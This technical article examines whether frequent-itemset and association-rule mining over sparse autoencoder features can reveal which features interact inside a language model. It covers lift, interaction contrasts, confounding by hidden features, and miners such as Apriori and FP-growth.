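# Mining feature co-occurrence to find interactions inside language models

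## Sparse features, co-occurrence and interaction

Mining feature co-occurrence applies the data-mining algorithms that retailers use on shopping baskets to the internal activity of a language model. A retailer's database lists the items in each purchase, and the algorithms search these lists for items that customers often buy together. In a language model, the items are features, which are patterns that an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) extracts from the model's internal numbers. A basket is the set of features active on some stretch of text. Features interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Researchers who study how models compute their outputs want to know which features interact, but the baskets record only which features are active together.

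Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer adds two updates to this vector. One comes from attention, which moves information between tokens, and the other from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector on its own. The numbers at any of these points are the model's activations. At the end, the model converts the last vector into logits, the raw scores for each possible next token.

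### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is a single coordinate of an activation vector, usually in the hidden layer of an MLP. A model would be fairly easy to read if each neuron stood for one concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a neuron that has a large value on the word "blue" and a value near zero elsewhere. Changing this neuron also shifts the model's output towards or away from blue-related words. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they take large values on several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. The survey's definition also requires that changing the neuron affects the model's behaviour on those concepts.

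The usual explanation is superposition. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. If a model stores its concepts along such directions, each neuron's activation depends on several concepts. The concepts also interfere slightly with one another, but this is tolerable as long as few of them are present at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) developed the idea using small artificial networks.

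Superposition is still a hypothesis for large models, and Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) credits Cammarata with another reading, that much apparent polysemanticity comes from a neuron generalising over related patterns. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are a suitable unit for tracing a model's computation. The common preference for SAE features over neurons is therefore a working assumption.

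### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE takes an activation vector $x$ with $d$ numbers and rewrites it as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It has two halves:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i .$$

The first half, the encoder, multiplies $x$ by a matrix, adds a constant vector and applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The result $z$ is the sparse code, which has one number per feature, nearly all of them zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each $z_i$ by that feature's fixed direction $d_i$, then adds up the results and a constant vector. If only features 17 and 402 are active, with values 2 and 0.5, the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is $2d_{17} + 0.5d_{402}$ plus the constant vector. The reconstruction never matches $x$ exactly,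 and the difference is called the reconstruction error.

Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i| ,$$

where the first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second penalises activity. A larger $\lambda$ buys a shorter list of active features at the price of a worse copy. There is a loophole here, which is why designers usually fix the length of each $d_i$ at one: otherwise training could shrink every $z_i$, lengthen every $d_i$ to compensate, and lower the penalty without making the code any sparser.

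The dictionary size is the number of features, and it normally exceeds $d$. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), an early application to language models, set it to $R$ times the vector's length. For the small model Pythia-70M, whose residual stream has 512 numbers, $R = 2$ gives 1,024 features. SAE users also report L0, the average number of active features per token. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) used an SAE with about 16,000 features and an L0 of 41, so roughly one feature in four hundred was active on a typical token. A token with 41 active features contains 820 of the roughly 128 million possible feature pairs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the SAE with L0 closest to 100 at each layer.

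Features don't come with names, so researchers look at the texts on which a feature takes large values, or have a language model do so, and write down what those texts share (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026, *Position*). "The coffee feature" is therefore shorthand for "the feature whose strongest examples are about coffee".

### From activations to transactions

Basket analysis needs a table of yes/no values. Each row is a transaction, the set of features active on one unit of text, and each column is a feature. An itemset is any group of features, and it occurs in a transaction when all of them are active there. Building the table requires deciding how much text each row covers and when a feature counts as active.

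The smallest unit for counting co-occurrence is the token. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, count a feature as active when its value is above zero, and call the set of active features a signature. For a word of several tokens, they take the union of the tokens' signatures. Li and colleagues use a much coarser unit, splitting documents into blocks of 256 tokens. They count two features as co-occurring if each has a value above 1 somewhere in the same block, even if on different tokens.

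The choice of unit changes what a co-occurrence means. If "star" is active only on the first token of a sentence and "coffee" only on the ninth, they co-occur in a table of sentences but not in a table of tokens. Long units also contain more active features. A feature active on 1% of tokens, independently from one token to the next, would appear in $1 - 0.99^{256}$, or 92%, of 256-token blocks. The true share is lower because real features cluster (a coffee feature is active many times in an article on coffee and hardly at all elsewhere), but it still rises with the length of the unit. Mining long units mostly finds shared topics, while mining single tokens misses any pair of features active on different words, even though attention can combine them.

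The effect of the threshold depends on the type of SAE. With plain ReLU, zero is the natural threshold. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets anything below it to zero, so training already partly determines which features count as active. A top-$k$ SAE keeps only the $k$ largest values on each token. Bolik and colleagues point out that once the list is full, a new feature can enter only if another one leaves. This creates a negative dependence in the baskets that has nothing to do with how the language model uses the features. *Mining Mid-level Visual Patterns with Deep CNN Activations* (2015) had already used the same design on images, with one transaction per image patch listing the $K$ largest of 4,096 activations.

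At the other end, some features are active on a large share of all tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) call them dense in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* ("latent" is another word for an SAE feature). Because they are active so often, they co-occur with features of every kind.

A binary table discards the magnitudes of activations. Activations of 0.1 and 10 both become "active", although the second contributes a hundred times as much to the reconstruction. Discarding magnitudes may also blur what a feature means. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, describe a feature whose stronger activations fall inside the documentation strings of Python code, while its weaker ones occur in all sorts of text. A zero threshold treats both the same. A binary table also cannot show whether two features rise and fall together or trade off against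 each other while both stay above the threshold. A compromise, which Quirke and colleagues attribute to Gallifant and co-workers, keeps the strongest activations on each token, adds them up over the whole text and then applies a cut-off of 1, so magnitude affects which features count as active but is not recorded afterwards.

### Support, confidence, lift and phi

Take an invented table of 1,000 transactions and two features, "star" and "coffee".

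| | Coffee active | Coffee inactive | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Star active | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Star inactive | 30 | 870 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The support of an itemset is the share of transactions that contain it, here 20/1,000 = 0.02 for the pair. An association rule goes from an antecedent to a consequent, and its confidence is the share of transactions with the antecedent that also have the consequent. *Association Rules Mining with Auto-Encoders* (2023) defines both terms this way. The rule "star, therefore coffee" has confidence 20/100 = 0.2, while the reverse rule, "coffee, therefore star", has confidence 20/50 = 0.4. The "therefore" is notation and does not imply causation.

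Neither number takes account of how common the features are to begin with. Lift does, by dividing the observed support by the support that independent features would have:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{0.02}{0.10 \times 0.05} = 4 .$$

The pair has a lift of 4, meaning that its two features are active together four times as often as they would be if they were independent. A lift of 1 means no association. Two dense features that are each active in 900 of the 1,000 transactions, and together in 810, have a high support of 0.81 but a lift of 1.

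The phi coefficient, one of the measures that Li and colleagues compared, is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no columns. It uses all four cells, including the transactions where neither feature is active:

$$\phi = \frac{20 \times 870 - 80 \times 30}{\sqrt{100 \times 900 \times 50 \times 950}} \approx 0.23 .$$

Phi ranges from −1 to 1, but it cannot reach 1 when two features differ in frequency. If all 50 coffee transactions also contained star, the confidence from coffee to star would be 1 and the lift 10, but phi would be only 0.69. Lift, by contrast, can be very high on little evidence. Two features that are each active only once in the whole table, in the same transaction, have a lift of 1,000.

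### When two features interact

An interaction concerns the model's output under four conditions: with both features present, with only the first, with only the second, and with neither. Write $f$ for some stated output, such as the logit of a particular next word. The interaction of two features is

$$f(\text{both}) - f(\text{first only}) - f(\text{second only}) + f(\text{neither}) .$$

*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) uses "Starbucks" as an example of a meaning that is more than "star" plus "coffee". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the logit for "Starbucks" is 4 with both features, 0.5 with star alone, 1 with coffee alone and 0 with neither. The separate effects add up to 1.5 and the joint effect is 4, so the interaction is $4 - 0.5 - 1 + 0 = 2.5$. This is also the difference between the 3.5 that coffee adds to the logit when star is present and the 1 it adds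 when star is absent. An interaction can also be negative. If either feature alone gave 4 and both together still gave 4, the interaction would be −4, indicating that the two features have redundant effects on the logit. The same alternating sum extends to three or more features.

The conditions correspond to the four inner cells of the basket table, but the cells now hold outputs instead of counts, and neither set of numbers determines the other. Star and coffee could still have a lift of 4 if the joint logit were 1.5 and the interaction zero. Conversely, two features that almost never occur together in real text might interact strongly whenever an experimenter activates both.

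*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) obtains the four outputs by subtracting the contribution $z_i d_i$ of each removed feature from the model's own activation, then running the remaining layers. Everything else in the activation stays in place, including the reconstruction error. The features that are kept form a coalition. Because the other features stay as they were, the measured interaction applies to one background and may change with another. It also depends on the choice of output. Two features that each add 1 to the log-odds of a word, starting from even odds, have no interaction on that scale. On the probability scale, the values with both features, each one alone, and neither are 0.88, 0.73, 0.73 and 0.50, so the interaction is about −0.08.

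It is tempting to think that the decoder rules interactions out, because it simply adds the features' contributions. It does add them, but only at one point in the model, and the layers after that point are not linear. A small example reproduces the Starbucks numbers. Let $s$ and $c$ be the activations of star and coffee, equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent, and let the rest of the model compute

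$$f = 0.5\,s + c + 2.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s + c - 1) .$$

The last term represents one neuron in a later MLP. Either feature alone raises the neuron's input only to zero, so the neuron stays off. Together they raise the input to 1, and the neuron produces the whole surplus of 2.5. The decoder's sum is exact throughout. If both activations are 0.5, the neuron stays off and the interaction vanishes, but a binary table with a zero threshold still records the same basket as before.

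Real transformers have several such steps. Attention weights depend on products between the vectors of different tokens, so a feature on one token can change how much a feature on another counts. Normalisation divides a vector by its overall size, so adding one feature rescales all the others. Ma and colleagues prove that effects add up if everything from the intervention to the measured output is affine (a linear map plus a constant) over the activations tested.

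Whether an interaction is visible also depends on the SAE's dictionary. A large SAE may have a feature for "Starbucks" itself. In that case, the model has already combined "star" and "coffee" before the SAE's layer, and the two features may show no interaction there. Koromilas and colleagues object that such a feature hides how its parts combine, so they include product terms in their decoder.

We can compute frequent itemsets, association rules and concept lattices (hierarchies of shared features) from lists of active features. Can these show which features interact inside a language model? If they can't do so alone, do they narrow the search enough for interventions to determine which ones do?

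## What counts of joint activation can and cannot show

Counts of joint activation depend on the corpus and on the layers before the SAE, while interactions between features depend on the layers after it, which turn the activation into an output. Replacing the weights in all of those later layers with random numbers would make the model produce gibberish, but every count on the same corpus would be unchanged. Deleting half of the articles about coffee from the corpus would change the counts but not the function the model computes.

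Any link between how often features activate together and whether they interact must come from training, which fits the earlier and later layers to the same kind of text. Only experiments can show how strong that link is.

### Frequent pairs that add, rare pairs that multiply

In the three cases below, two features are each active in 1,000 of 100,000 transactions. If the features were independent, they would be active together in about 10. The variables $a$ and $b$ equal 1 when the first and second features, respectively, are active and 0 otherwise.

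| Joint activations | Lift | Phi | Output | Interaction |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 0.49 | $a + b$ | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | $ab$ | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.01 | $a + b + c\,ab$ | $c$, which could be anything |

Co-occurrence above chance is neither sufficient nor necessary for two features to interact. Suppose one pair activates together 500 times, enough to put it near the top of any list ranked by co-occurrence. If the output is 2 when both features are active, 1 when only one is and 0 when neither is, their effects simply add and there is no interaction. Suppose another pair activates together 10 times, as often as chance predicts. Mining for co-occurrence would miss this pair even if its features affect the output only in combination.

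The problem is worse for the pair that never fires together. The functions $a + b$ and $a + b + 5ab$ give the same output on all 100,000 transactions, so even a complete record of the model's outputs on this corpus would not distinguish them. Finding $c$ requires either new text in which both features are active or an intervention that activates both.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a similar result for single features. If an intervention moves the activation in a direction along which natural prompts never vary, one can add to the model's function a linear term that is zero on every natural prompt and has any slope in that direction. This term doesn't change the correlations, rank tests or regression coefficients computed from the prompts, but it can give the intervention's effect any value. The table's last row is the same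 argument with a product in place of the linear term.

Guo and colleagues also tested how much this matters in practice, on four combinations of a model and an SAE. They compared two ways of predicting the effect of removing a feature. One used a regression of the output on the feature's activation, and the other used the model's gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activation. Among removals that had some effect, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91–97% of cases and the regression in only 17–35%. The regression scored this low partly because it used only the last token, so it predicted zero for any feature inactive there, and they counted a zero as wrong. Still, if covariation predicts the effect of one feature this poorly, there is little reason to expect it to do better for two.

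*Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) defines interaction in a way that does depend on the data. It fits the additive function with the lowest average error over the data, and defines the pure interaction as the part of the output that this function misses. If $a$ and $b$ are always active together, then $ab = a$ on every input, so an additive function fits perfectly and the pure interaction is zero. This measures how much an additive description would miss on ordinary text. The four-output definition still gives an interaction of 1, because it includes what happens when someone activates one feature without the other.

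Ma and colleagues separate co-occurring features by taking the 16 features with the largest activations at one position in a prompt and keeping or removing each one independently, with probability one half in their main experiments. Across these interventions, every pair has an expected lift of 1, whatever its lift in the corpus. Natural co-occurrence still determines which pairs they can study, because two features that are never active at the same position never enter the same experiment.

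### Rules that predict an output

Mining has the best chance of finding interactions when the transactions also record the model's output. If an output event $y$, such as "the model's most likely next word is Starbucks", is added as an item to each transaction where it occurs, a miner can look for rules from two features $A$ and $B$ to $y$.

A high confidence for such a rule is not enough. Suppose $y$ has probability 0.7 with both features, 0.4 with either alone and 0.1 with neither. The rule from the pair beats both single-feature rules, yet each feature adds 0.3 whether or not the other is present. To find an interaction, we have to compare the effect of $A$ when $B$ is active,

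$$P(y \mid A, B) - P(y \mid \text{not } A, B),$$

with its effect when $B$ is inactive,

$$P(y \mid A, \text{not } B) - P(y \mid \text{neither}).$$

Subtracting the second expression from the first gives

$$P(y \mid A, B) - P(y \mid A, \text{not } B) - P(y \mid \text{not } A, B) + P(y \mid \text{neither}).$$

Epidemiologists call this the interaction contrast, as *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* explains. It has the same form as the interaction defined earlier, but uses observed frequencies instead of outputs under intervention. A miner can compute it from ordinary supports. For example, the number of transactions with $A$ but not $B$ is the number with $A$ minus the number with both.

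The contrast depends on the scale. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, use it for trials in which patients receive both treatments, one or neither. They point out that the absence of interaction on one scale implies interaction on another. Here is one set of probabilities on three scales.

| Scale | Both | $A$ only | $B$ only | Neither | Contrast |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
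| Probability | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Log probability | −0.92 | −1.61 | −1.61 | −2.30 | 0 |
| Log odds | −0.41 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −2.20 | 0.17 |

Each feature doubles the probability and the two together quadruple it, so their effects multiply exactly and add on the log scale. The interaction's sign can also depend on the scale. If the probability is 0.5 with neither feature, 0.3 with either one alone and 0.15 with both, the contrast is +0.05 on probabilities and −0.18 on log probabilities. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* states that if both factors affect the outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both. A claim that two features interact is therefore incomplete without a scale.

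Some interactions remain under any change of scale that preserves order. Suppose $A$ raises the probability of $y$ when $B$ is active, but lowers it or has no effect when $B$ is inactive. Then no such rescaling can make the effects of $A$ and $B$ additive. These interactions would be the safest for a mining method to report.

Logits are a natural scale for a language model, but a mined rule doesn't measure them. Its confidences are averages over many contexts, and the log odds of an average probability is not the average of the log odds.

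Measuring how much better two features predict the output together than separately can't replace the four-way comparison, because it can miss an interaction. König and colleagues show this with two systems. In the first, the output is $X_1 + X_2$ and the inputs are independent. In the second, the output is $X_1 + X_2 + \sqrt{6}\,X_1X_2$ and the inputs have a correlation of 0.5. In both systems, each input alone explains half of the variance of the output, and the two together explain all of it. In the second system, the product term makes the pair more informative than its parts, but the correlation makes the parts redundant, and the two effects cancel.

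Another shortcut is to keep only the transactions in which $y$ occurred and look for features that are active together there. This can work, but only with a correction. The number of such transactions in each of the four cells is the cell's overall count times its probability of $y$. Write $\text{OR}$ for the odds ratio, the product of the "both" and "neither" counts divided by the product of the other two. Then

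$$\text{OR among cases of } y = \text{OR in all transactions} \times \frac{P(y \mid A,B)\,P(y \mid \text{neither})}{P(y \mid A, \text{not } B)\,P(y \mid \text{not } A, B)} .$$

The last factor is the interaction on the multiplicative scale, which equals 1 when there is no interaction. The pair with 500 joint activations has an overall odds ratio of 197, so it would have the same odds ratio among the cases of $y$ even if $y$ had nothing to do with either feature. *Causal Inference with Case-Only Studies in Injury Epidemiology Research* (Rundle, Bader and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in medicine. Studies that look only at cases can estimate an interaction if the two exposures are independent in the population. Rundle and colleagues looked at such studies of pedestrians who had been drinking and found none that noted this assumption, although drinking varies with age. Miners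 can divide by the overall odds ratio because they have all the transactions, not just the cases.

### A third feature behind the pair

Trials assign treatments at random, so the four groups of patients differ only by chance in everything else, whereas the four groups of transactions can differ in any number of ways.

Suppose the SAE has features for "star" ($A$), "coffee" ($B$), and "Starbucks" ($C$). Let $y$ be the prediction "latte", which depends only on $C$ and has probability 0.9 when $C$ is active and 0.1 otherwise. In these invented figures, $C$ is active mostly where $A$ and $B$ are both active.

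| | Both | Star only | Coffee only | Neither |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Share with $C$ active | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Probability of $y$ | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Removing star, coffee or both would change nothing as long as $C$ stayed in place, yet the contrast for star and coffee is 0.4, which looks like a strong interaction. Comparing transactions with the same value of $C$ gives a contrast of zero, but this requires knowing that $C$ is the feature to hold fixed.

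A third feature can also hide an interaction. Suppose that without $C$ the probability is 0.6 when both features are active, 0.2 when only one is, and 0.1 when neither is, which gives a contrast of 0.3. If $C$ lowers the probability by 0.4 and is active in three quarters of the transactions with both features and in none of the others, the probability with both features drops to 0.3 and the observed contrast is zero.

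Geneticists call a false interaction between genes phantom epistasis. de los Campos, Sorensen and Toro (2019), in *Imperfect Linkage Disequilibrium Generates Phantom Epistasis (& Perils of Big Data)*, analyse two genetic markers that have no effect themselves but are correlated with an unobserved variant that has one. They derive three conditions for a false interaction to appear. The variant must be correlated with at least one marker, the markers must not fully account for the variant in a linear regression, and the variant and both markers must all depend on one another. SAE features on ordinary text will often meet all three conditions.

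They then simulated traits with a single additive cause, using real human genotypes, and tested for interactions at the 5% level. When the markers were uncorrelated, about 5% of the tests were positive, as expected. When the squared correlation between the markers was about 0.1, the rate reached 28% in the largest sample, of 250,000 people. The rate grew with sample size because small remaining effects of the hidden cause are detectable in a large sample. Mining is exposed to both problems because it uses very large samples and selects correlated pairs. The pair with 500 joint activations has a squared correlation of 0.24, a little above the range of 0.1 to 0.2 where false positives peaked.

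Geneticists usually adjust for the additive effects they can observe, but *Phantom epistasis through the lens of genealogies* notes that this does not guarantee success. People who study language models can remove the two features and run the model again, which geneticists can't easily do with their subjects.

### Why co-occurrence might still be a useful guide

Features that often activate together may still be more likely to interact. The phrase "pick up" appears often in training data, so a model may learn to treat it as a unit instead of combining "pick" and "up" each time. If training generally has this effect on frequent combinations, co-occurrence could be a good way to choose which pairs to test, though it can't show whether any particular pair interacts.

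Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026), in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases*, looked for such units. They trained a classifier to recognise a model's internal vector for the ordinary preposition "up", then applied it to "up" in phrases like "pick up". They used two predictors of the classifier's output, the logarithm of the phrase's count and the log odds that "up" follows the verb. In mining terms, the count is the phrase's support, and the log odds are a rescaled version of the confidence of the rule from the verb to "up". In all four text models they tested, the classifier gave "up" a lower probability of being the preposition in frequent phrases and in phrases where "up" was more predictable from the verb.

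This could just mean that "up" has a different sense in common phrases. They therefore retrained the classifier with examples of "up" inside words such as "cup" and "puppy". The effect of frequency appeared again in all four models. Predictability had no effect in the smallest model and the opposite effect in one of the others. The evidence here is therefore stronger for support than for confidence. Neither result is evidence of interaction yet, because the surrounding words could shift the vector for "up" by addition alone.

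*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that training counts shape a model's internals. The researchers studied 25 factual relations, such as which instrument a musician plays. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from the model's vector for the subject (Miles Davis) to its vector for the answer (trumpet). They used the map to edit the subject's vector and checked whether the model's answer changed as intended. The success rate correlated at 0.82 with how often subjects and answers appeared together in the training text, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the answer alone.

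That 0.82 doesn't quite help the case for mining, though I expect an advocate to cite it. At high frequency, a linear function approximates the model's computation well. The approximation holds for one relation at a time, so it leaves open whether features of the subject and of the relation interact. It certainly does not show that frequent combinations are more nonlinear than rare ones.

There is also evidence of interactions that co-occurrence counts would not reveal. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) split a word's average vector into a part for the word, a part for its grammatical class and a remainder for the combination, such as "walk" used as a verb. They found a remainder in all six pretrained transformers they examined. They also trained small networks on artificial languages in which word and class had purely additive effects on next-token scores. Every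 word occurred equally often in every class, so each combination had a lift of exactly 1. Networks with ReLU units still developed a detectable remainder in 45% of runs, against 5% expected by chance, though it was usually tiny. Koromilas and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.06 between co-occurrence and the interaction weights that their SAE learns.

Guo and colleagues conclude that observational scores remain useful for finding candidates. That seems right as a default, but the scores' usefulness for pairs needs a separate test. A researcher would pick pairs from the whole range of lift, including pairs with a lift near 1, and match them on how often and how strongly each feature is active. The researcher would then intervene on the features to measure each pair's interaction on one stated output and scale. The interaction can change with the other features present, and Ma and colleagues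 average it over random subsets of them. Positive and negative values can cancel in this average, so the test should also record the average absolute value.

The test should report what share of the pairs that mining ranks highest interact strongly, compared with matched random pairs. If these shares were 10% and 1%, finding ten strong interactions would mean testing about 100 pairs instead of 1,000, even though nine in ten candidates were wrong. The test should also estimate how many strong interactions the ranking misses, so it needs to include pairs with low lift. A natural baseline is to rank pairs by the size of the features' separate effects, which also requires no joint interventions.

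### Triples and the pairwise baseline

With three features, co-occurrence is also misleading because associations within pairs can by themselves produce a large excess of triples. Suppose that, out of 1,575 transactions, 1,000 have none of the three features active, 100 have only the first, 100 only the second, and 100 only the third. Each pair is active without the third feature in 50, and all three are active in 125. Each feature is then active in 325 transactions, so independence would predict about 14 triples. The observed 125 is a lift of 9, but the pairwise associations account for all of the excess.

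To see this, we need a baseline that reproduces the frequencies of single features and pairs and assumes as little else as possible. Writing $x_i$ for 1 or 0, it has the form

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z} \prod_i u_i^{x_i} \prod_{i<j} v_{ij}^{x_i x_j} ,$$

where the factors $u_i$ adjust how common each feature is, the couplings $v_{ij}$ adjust the pairs and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The logarithm of $P(x)$ is a sum of terms for features and pairs, so statisticians call this a log-linear model without three-way terms. Physicists call it a pairwise maximum-entropy model, since it has the most entropy, or uncertainty, of all distributions with those frequencies. In the example, $u_i = 0.1$ for each feature and $v_{ij} = 5$ for each pair, so the triple has a weight of $0.1^3 \times 5^3 = 0.125$ relative to the empty transaction. That is exactly 125 for every 1,000.

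Neuroscientists use this baseline to study neurons that fire together. *Impact of triplet correlations on neural population codes* (2014) measures a triplet correlation as the probability that three neurons fire at once relative to the pairwise prediction. Shida and Ozaki (2026), in *Higher-order statistical structure in perfume item combinations beyond a pairwise maximum-entropy model*, apply the baseline to the ingredient lists of 1,979 perfumes. Among the 50 most common ingredients, 464 of the 19,600 possible triples deviated from the baseline by more than a set threshold, compared with an average of 204 in artificial data generated from the baseline. Leather, pepper and saffron never appeared together, though the baseline predicted about six perfumes with all three.

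Like lift, the couplings and leftovers describe the data. They provide information about a model's output only if the output is one of the items. For two features and the output $y$, the three-way term that the baseline omits is exactly the interaction contrast on the log-odds scale, which was 0.17 in the earlier example. This term is just as open to confounding by a third feature associated with the pair.

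Counts of feature triples have the same weakness. *Searching for collective behavior in a network of real neurons* (2013) notes that unobserved neurons could create apparent higher-order effects among the observed ones, even if every real connection were between two neurons. For an SAE with 16,000 features, a pairwise baseline would need a coupling for every pair, and there would be about 680 billion triples to check against it. In practice, a researcher would fit the baseline to a small selection of features, and the features left out could create the same kind of apparent effects as unobserved neurons.

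## Mining frequent itemsets and association rules from activations

A frequent-itemset miner takes a table of transactions and a minimum support, and lists every itemset with at least that support. It can then split each itemset into an antecedent and a consequent to get association rules. The two best-known miners, Apriori and FP-growth, produce the same list from the same table. They differ in how much time and memory they use, which matters a good deal when the table has a row for every token and a column for every SAE feature.

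### Apriori on five transactions

In an example with three features, the transactions are ABC, AB, AC, BC and ABC, and the minimum support is 3. Apriori scans these transactions once for each itemset size.

| Pass | Candidates | Support | Frequent |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 4, 4, 4 | all three |
| 2 | AB, AC, BC | 3, 3, 3 | all three |
| 3 | ABC | 2 | none |

Apriori relies on the fact that adding a feature to an itemset never raises its support. Every transaction that contains ABC also contains AB, so ABC can't have the higher count. If AB had occurred only twice, Apriori would have discarded ABC without counting it. It builds the candidates of each size by joining frequent itemsets that are one feature smaller, and drops any candidate with an infrequent subset. This saves nothing with three features, but in a dictionary of 16,384 features of which 2,000 reach the minimum support,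 it cuts the number of pairs to count from 134 million to 2 million.

The pair AB gives the rule A → B with a confidence of 3/4. The pair passes the threshold, but its lift is 0.6/(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.94, so A and B occur together slightly less often than they would if they were independent. The same is true of AC and BC, and in general itemsets are often frequent only because their individual features are frequent.

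A miner can't prune by lift in the same way, because lift can rise as an itemset grows. Suppose A and B are each active in half of the transactions, independently, and C is active exactly when A and B are in the same state. Every pair then has a lift of 1, but ABC has a lift of 2. A miner can't prune interactions this way either. If the output is the product $abc$, the three features have a joint effect, but no two of them have one when the third is absent.

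Apriori's pruning rule helps measure interactions when an output event $y$ is one of the items. If {A, B, $y$} is frequent, all of its subsets are too, and the miner has therefore already counted every support that the interaction contrast requires. However, it misses negative interactions in which A and B each make $y$ more likely but together suppress it, because {A, B, $y$} is then too rare to reach the list of frequent itemsets. Adding "not $y$" as a second item would fix this, but "not $y$" occurs in nearly every transaction, and items that common cause other problems.

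### FP-growth and its tree

Apriori rereads the table for every itemset size and keeps its candidates in memory. Pei et al. (2007) estimate that finding a single frequent itemset of 100 items can require up to $5 \times 10^{30}$ units of memory. *Mining Frequent Patterns without Candidate Generation* (Han, Pei and Yin) introduced FP-growth, which compresses the transactions into a tree and mines the tree without generating candidates.

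FP-growth reads the table twice. On the first reading it counts the single features and drops the infrequent ones. On the second it sorts each transaction by overall frequency and adds it to the tree, so that transactions with the same opening features share a branch. The five transactions, with ties broken alphabetically, give this tree:

```
root
├── A:4
│   ├── B:3
│   │   └── C:2
│   └── C:1
└── B:1
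    └── C:1
```

The table has 12 entries and the tree has six nodes. To find the frequent itemsets that contain C, FP-growth goes to each C in the tree and follows its branch back to the root. The branches contain AB twice, A once and B once. So A and B each occur with C three times, and all three occur together twice. AC and BC pass, and ABC fails, as in Apriori. On larger tables, FP-growth builds a small tree from these branches and repeats the procedure inside it.

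FP-growth doesn't solve the problem of the 100-item set, however. If all 100 items are frequent together, each of their $2^{100} - 1$ (about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$) non-empty subsets is frequent too. Any algorithm that lists every frequent itemset needs at least enough time to write them all out.

### Closed and maximal itemsets

Repeated text in language-model data can easily produce a huge number of frequent itemsets. In a model that reads from left to right, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it. If 100 documents open with the same copyright notice, each token of the notice has the same active features in all 100. Suppose the SAE activates 64 features per token and the minimum support is 100. Every nonempty subset of the 64 features active on one token of the notice is then frequent, which gives $2^{64} - 1$ itemsets, about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$.

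An itemset is closed if adding any other feature lowers its support. If the 64 features appear only in the notice, all their subsets have a support of 100, and only the full set of 64 is closed. Listing only the closed itemsets loses no information, because the support of any frequent itemset is the highest support among the closed itemsets that contain it. Pei, Han and Mao, who developed the CLOSET miner to find them, say that closed itemsets have the same power as the full list but produce substantially fewer rules. Closed itemsets are also the feature sets of formal concepts, which *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) applies to SAEs.

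A frequent itemset is maximal if no larger itemset containing it is frequent. The list of maximal itemsets is shorter still, but it omits the supports of smaller itemsets. In the five-transaction example, all six frequent itemsets are closed, but only AB, AC and BC are maximal. These three tell us that A is frequent, but not that its support is 4. We can't compute lift without the supports of single features, so maximal itemsets are of little use here.

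Closed itemsets also have a weakness, since they require exact repetition. Suppose the notice appears 120 times, sometimes after other text, so that its activations vary a little. In 100 copies all 64 features are active, and in each of the other 20 a different feature is missing. Leaving out any combination of those 20 features gives a closed itemset, because adding any of them back lowers the support. The number of closed itemsets therefore goes from 1 to $2^{20}$, or about a million. SAE activations near the threshold will produce many small variations like these. Removing duplicate documents before mining helps with copyright notices but not with common phrases.

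### Choosing patterns by description length

Another approach gives up the complete list and looks for a small set of patterns that together describe the table well. Galbrun (2022), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining*, surveys methods that choose the set of patterns $M$ which minimises

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M),$$

where $L(M)$ is the number of bits needed to write down the patterns and $L(D \mid M)$ is the number needed to write down the data $D$ using them. In the version closest to itemset mining, each pattern has a codeword, and the length of the codeword is $-\log_2$ of the pattern's share of all uses. Patterns that occur often therefore get short codewords. Single features always stay in the code table, so that the patterns can reproduce every transaction exactly.

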